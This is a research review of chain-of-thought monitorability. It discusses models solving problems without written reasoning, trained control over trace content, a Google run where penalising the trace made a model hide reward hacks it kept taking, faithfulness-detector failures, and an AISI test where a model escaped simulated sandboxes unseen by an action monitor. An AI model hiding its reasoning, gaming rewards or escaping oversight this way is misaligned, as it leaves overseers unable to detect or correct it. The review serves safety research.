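The labels can be wrong. A model that solves a hard problem only some of the time can fail by chance when the hint is removed, so a genuine solution gets labeled a shortcut. With the flawed reward, an ordinary wrong answer that happens to be divisible by 5 also counts as a shortcut.

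Early confidence can also arise without cheating, for instance when a model is asked for 7 × 8 and can answer without writing any steps. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult mathematics problems, but problems in ordinary use vary in difficulty, so a detector would need a threshold for how early is too early on a given problem. An alarm is probably best read as a sign that the steps contributed little to the answer. That gives a monitor reason not to rely on them, but it doesn't show that the model cheated.

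### Models can do more without writing

If traces are most informative when a model needs them, they should become less informative as models learn to do more without them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how models develop the ability to do without a trace and the ability to control what their traces contain.

The first ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text before any training to reason. Researchers measure such prediction by perplexity. For a text y of n tokens,

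perplexity = p(y)^(−1/n)

where p(y) is the product of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without written steps, and that some changes to a network's architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control over the trace.

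OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their traces. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence on perplexity and mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs its input through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping would ease the limit on layers that explained why models struggled to combine two facts when answering directly.

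AISI tested how well released and unreleased models solve mathematics problems without written working, and rated the problems by how long strong competition students would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take such students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

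A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write out its reasoning when allowed to, so these results don't by themselves show that traces have become less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes more direct evidence from OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra. On OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra's ability to solve problems without written steps could plausibly explain this, but Astra differs from its predecessors in other ways too.

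The evidence on how well models can control their traces is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell with more training after the initial stage and with longer thinking. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control. The two studies may have covered different kinds of training, and control also differs between companies' models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, although it is older.

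In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces when told to, but they still had difficulty doing so in traces of tens of thousands of words. The tests didn't measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

### When training penalises the trace

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts here are reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

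| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting only suspicious words would have made the problem appear to be shrinking, while the solutions suggested that it was growing. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. A careful reader could therefore still have spotted most hacks, though the model wrote much less about them.

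In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the other run, but both runs were small and neither was part of training a model that Google released.

OpenAI had also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models but found no clear loss of monitorability. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough grading pressure would reduce monitorability. The size of the effect may depend on how strongly and for how long training rewards or penalises the trace.

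This complicates one remedy for shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues rewarded every step that passed a check, their models got much better at problems with changed rules. Google's accident also involved judging the trace, but the result was bad. The results probably differed because a model can earn a reward for correct calculations by calculating correctly, but it can avoid a penalty for describing a shortcut either by not taking the shortcut or by not describing it. Step rewards could still teach a model to write acceptable steps that it doesn't use, so anyone using these rewards would need to test whether the answers depend on the steps.

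Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model's reasoning to retain as much information as possible about its eventual output. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. It largely restored monitorability in models whose traces other training had made less informative. In ordinary models, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The decline in monitorability therefore isn't inevitable, but these results don't guarantee that traces will reveal behaviour nobody thought to test.

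### Do the monitors themselves generalize?

A detector that judges traces may itself fail on data unlike its training data. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of faithfulness detector on 14,996 traces from eight model families, covering questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning.

They require a detector to give the same verdict on two traces that differ only in ways that don't affect faithfulness, such as wording or language. They changed the traces in ten ways, seven of which should leave the verdict unchanged and three of which should change it.

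All existing detectors became less accurate on new subjects, models and languages, with AUROC falling by at least 0.15. One dropped from 0.77 to 0.48 in another language, which is no better than guessing. Moving a detector to other models in the same family gave an AUROC of 0.58–0.66, and moving it from models with public weights to commercial ones gave 0.52–0.60. Training on three or four models raised the average for new models to 0.65, which is still poor.

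The researchers also measured how often a detector changed its verdict when it shouldn't have. Distribution shift accounted for a rate of only 0.050 with one existing detector and 0.074 with SIFT, their own detector, though they had expected more than 0.25. Over 80% of the instability remained when they changed only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices.

SIFT tracks a model's internal activations across layers and reasoning steps, and its training penalises reliance on features that vary between settings. It reduced the total rate of changed verdicts by 64% compared with the best single run of another detector. According to the abstract, SIFT also reduces the part of that rate due to shift, but the figures here don't support that, since SIFT's is 0.074 and the comparison figure is 0.050. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector was almost as consistent, scoring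 0.71 overall to SIFT's 0.72. SIFT also declined to judge 51% of the traces.

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to reliable detection is random variation, not distribution shift. That is true only of consistency. Averaging four runs makes a detector's verdicts more consistent, but it won't make them accurate if the detector is guessing in a new language. The loss of at least 0.15 in AUROC is a separate problem, and more runs won't necessarily fix it.

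They also prove a limit on detectors that only observe how answers respond to edits of the prompt or steps. Such a detector cannot distinguish a model that uses its steps from one in which a hidden process happens to produce the same response to every edit. This makes internal measurements attractive in principle, although SIFT uses them and still has most of the practical problems.

Detecting misbehaviour doesn't always require knowing whether a trace is faithful, and a written plan to cheat may be recognisable in any subject. But a monitor tested on one model and one set of tasks could still lose accuracy on others, and running it only once wouldn't show how much of its verdict was due to chance.

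### When the direct answer is better

Asking for a trace makes answers worse on some tasks. On the artificial grammars, for example, asking GPT-4o for a trace would lower its accuracy by 23 points.

How useful a trace is to the user depends on how the model uses it. In the grammar example, the user could read the false rule about string length that led the model to the wrong answer. The model apparently had a better unwritten method but used the written rule once it had to explain itself. A model can therefore depend on steps it doesn't need, which qualifies the inference about informative traces. In the picture-rating experiment, by contrast, the trained models mostly ignored reasoning that described a different picture. A trace like that takes time and reveals little about the rating.

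As a compromise, the user could ask for both a direct answer and one with step-by-step reasoning, use the direct answer, and have a person check the cases where the two disagree. That would take a lot of checking, since with GPT-4o's accuracies on the grammar test, the answers would disagree on between 23% and 48% of the strings. The trace would also explain only the answer that came with it, not the direct answer. An explanation that the model writes after answering directly is no substitute for a trace, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 illustrates.

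OpenAI's work on evaluating monitorability suggests another compromise, which is to use a smaller model and have it reason for longer. It can match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. This can't help where the reasoning itself lowers accuracy, as in the grammar test, but it could help on problems that large models can increasingly solve without writing out their reasoning.

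Without a reasoning trace, a monitor has to rely on outputs and actions. That may be enough for a task like rating pictures, because people can test the ratings against examples with known scores. Relying on outputs and actions is riskier when an agent can do damage before anyone checks the result. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

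The choice between a direct answer and a reasoning trace is hardest for a single difficult question with serious consequences, such as a medical diagnosis from a scan, if the direct answer is more accurate and nobody can check it in time. Most agent work doesn't yet present this choice, because it takes more steps than any model can do in one go, and a trace usually helps both the model and the monitor.
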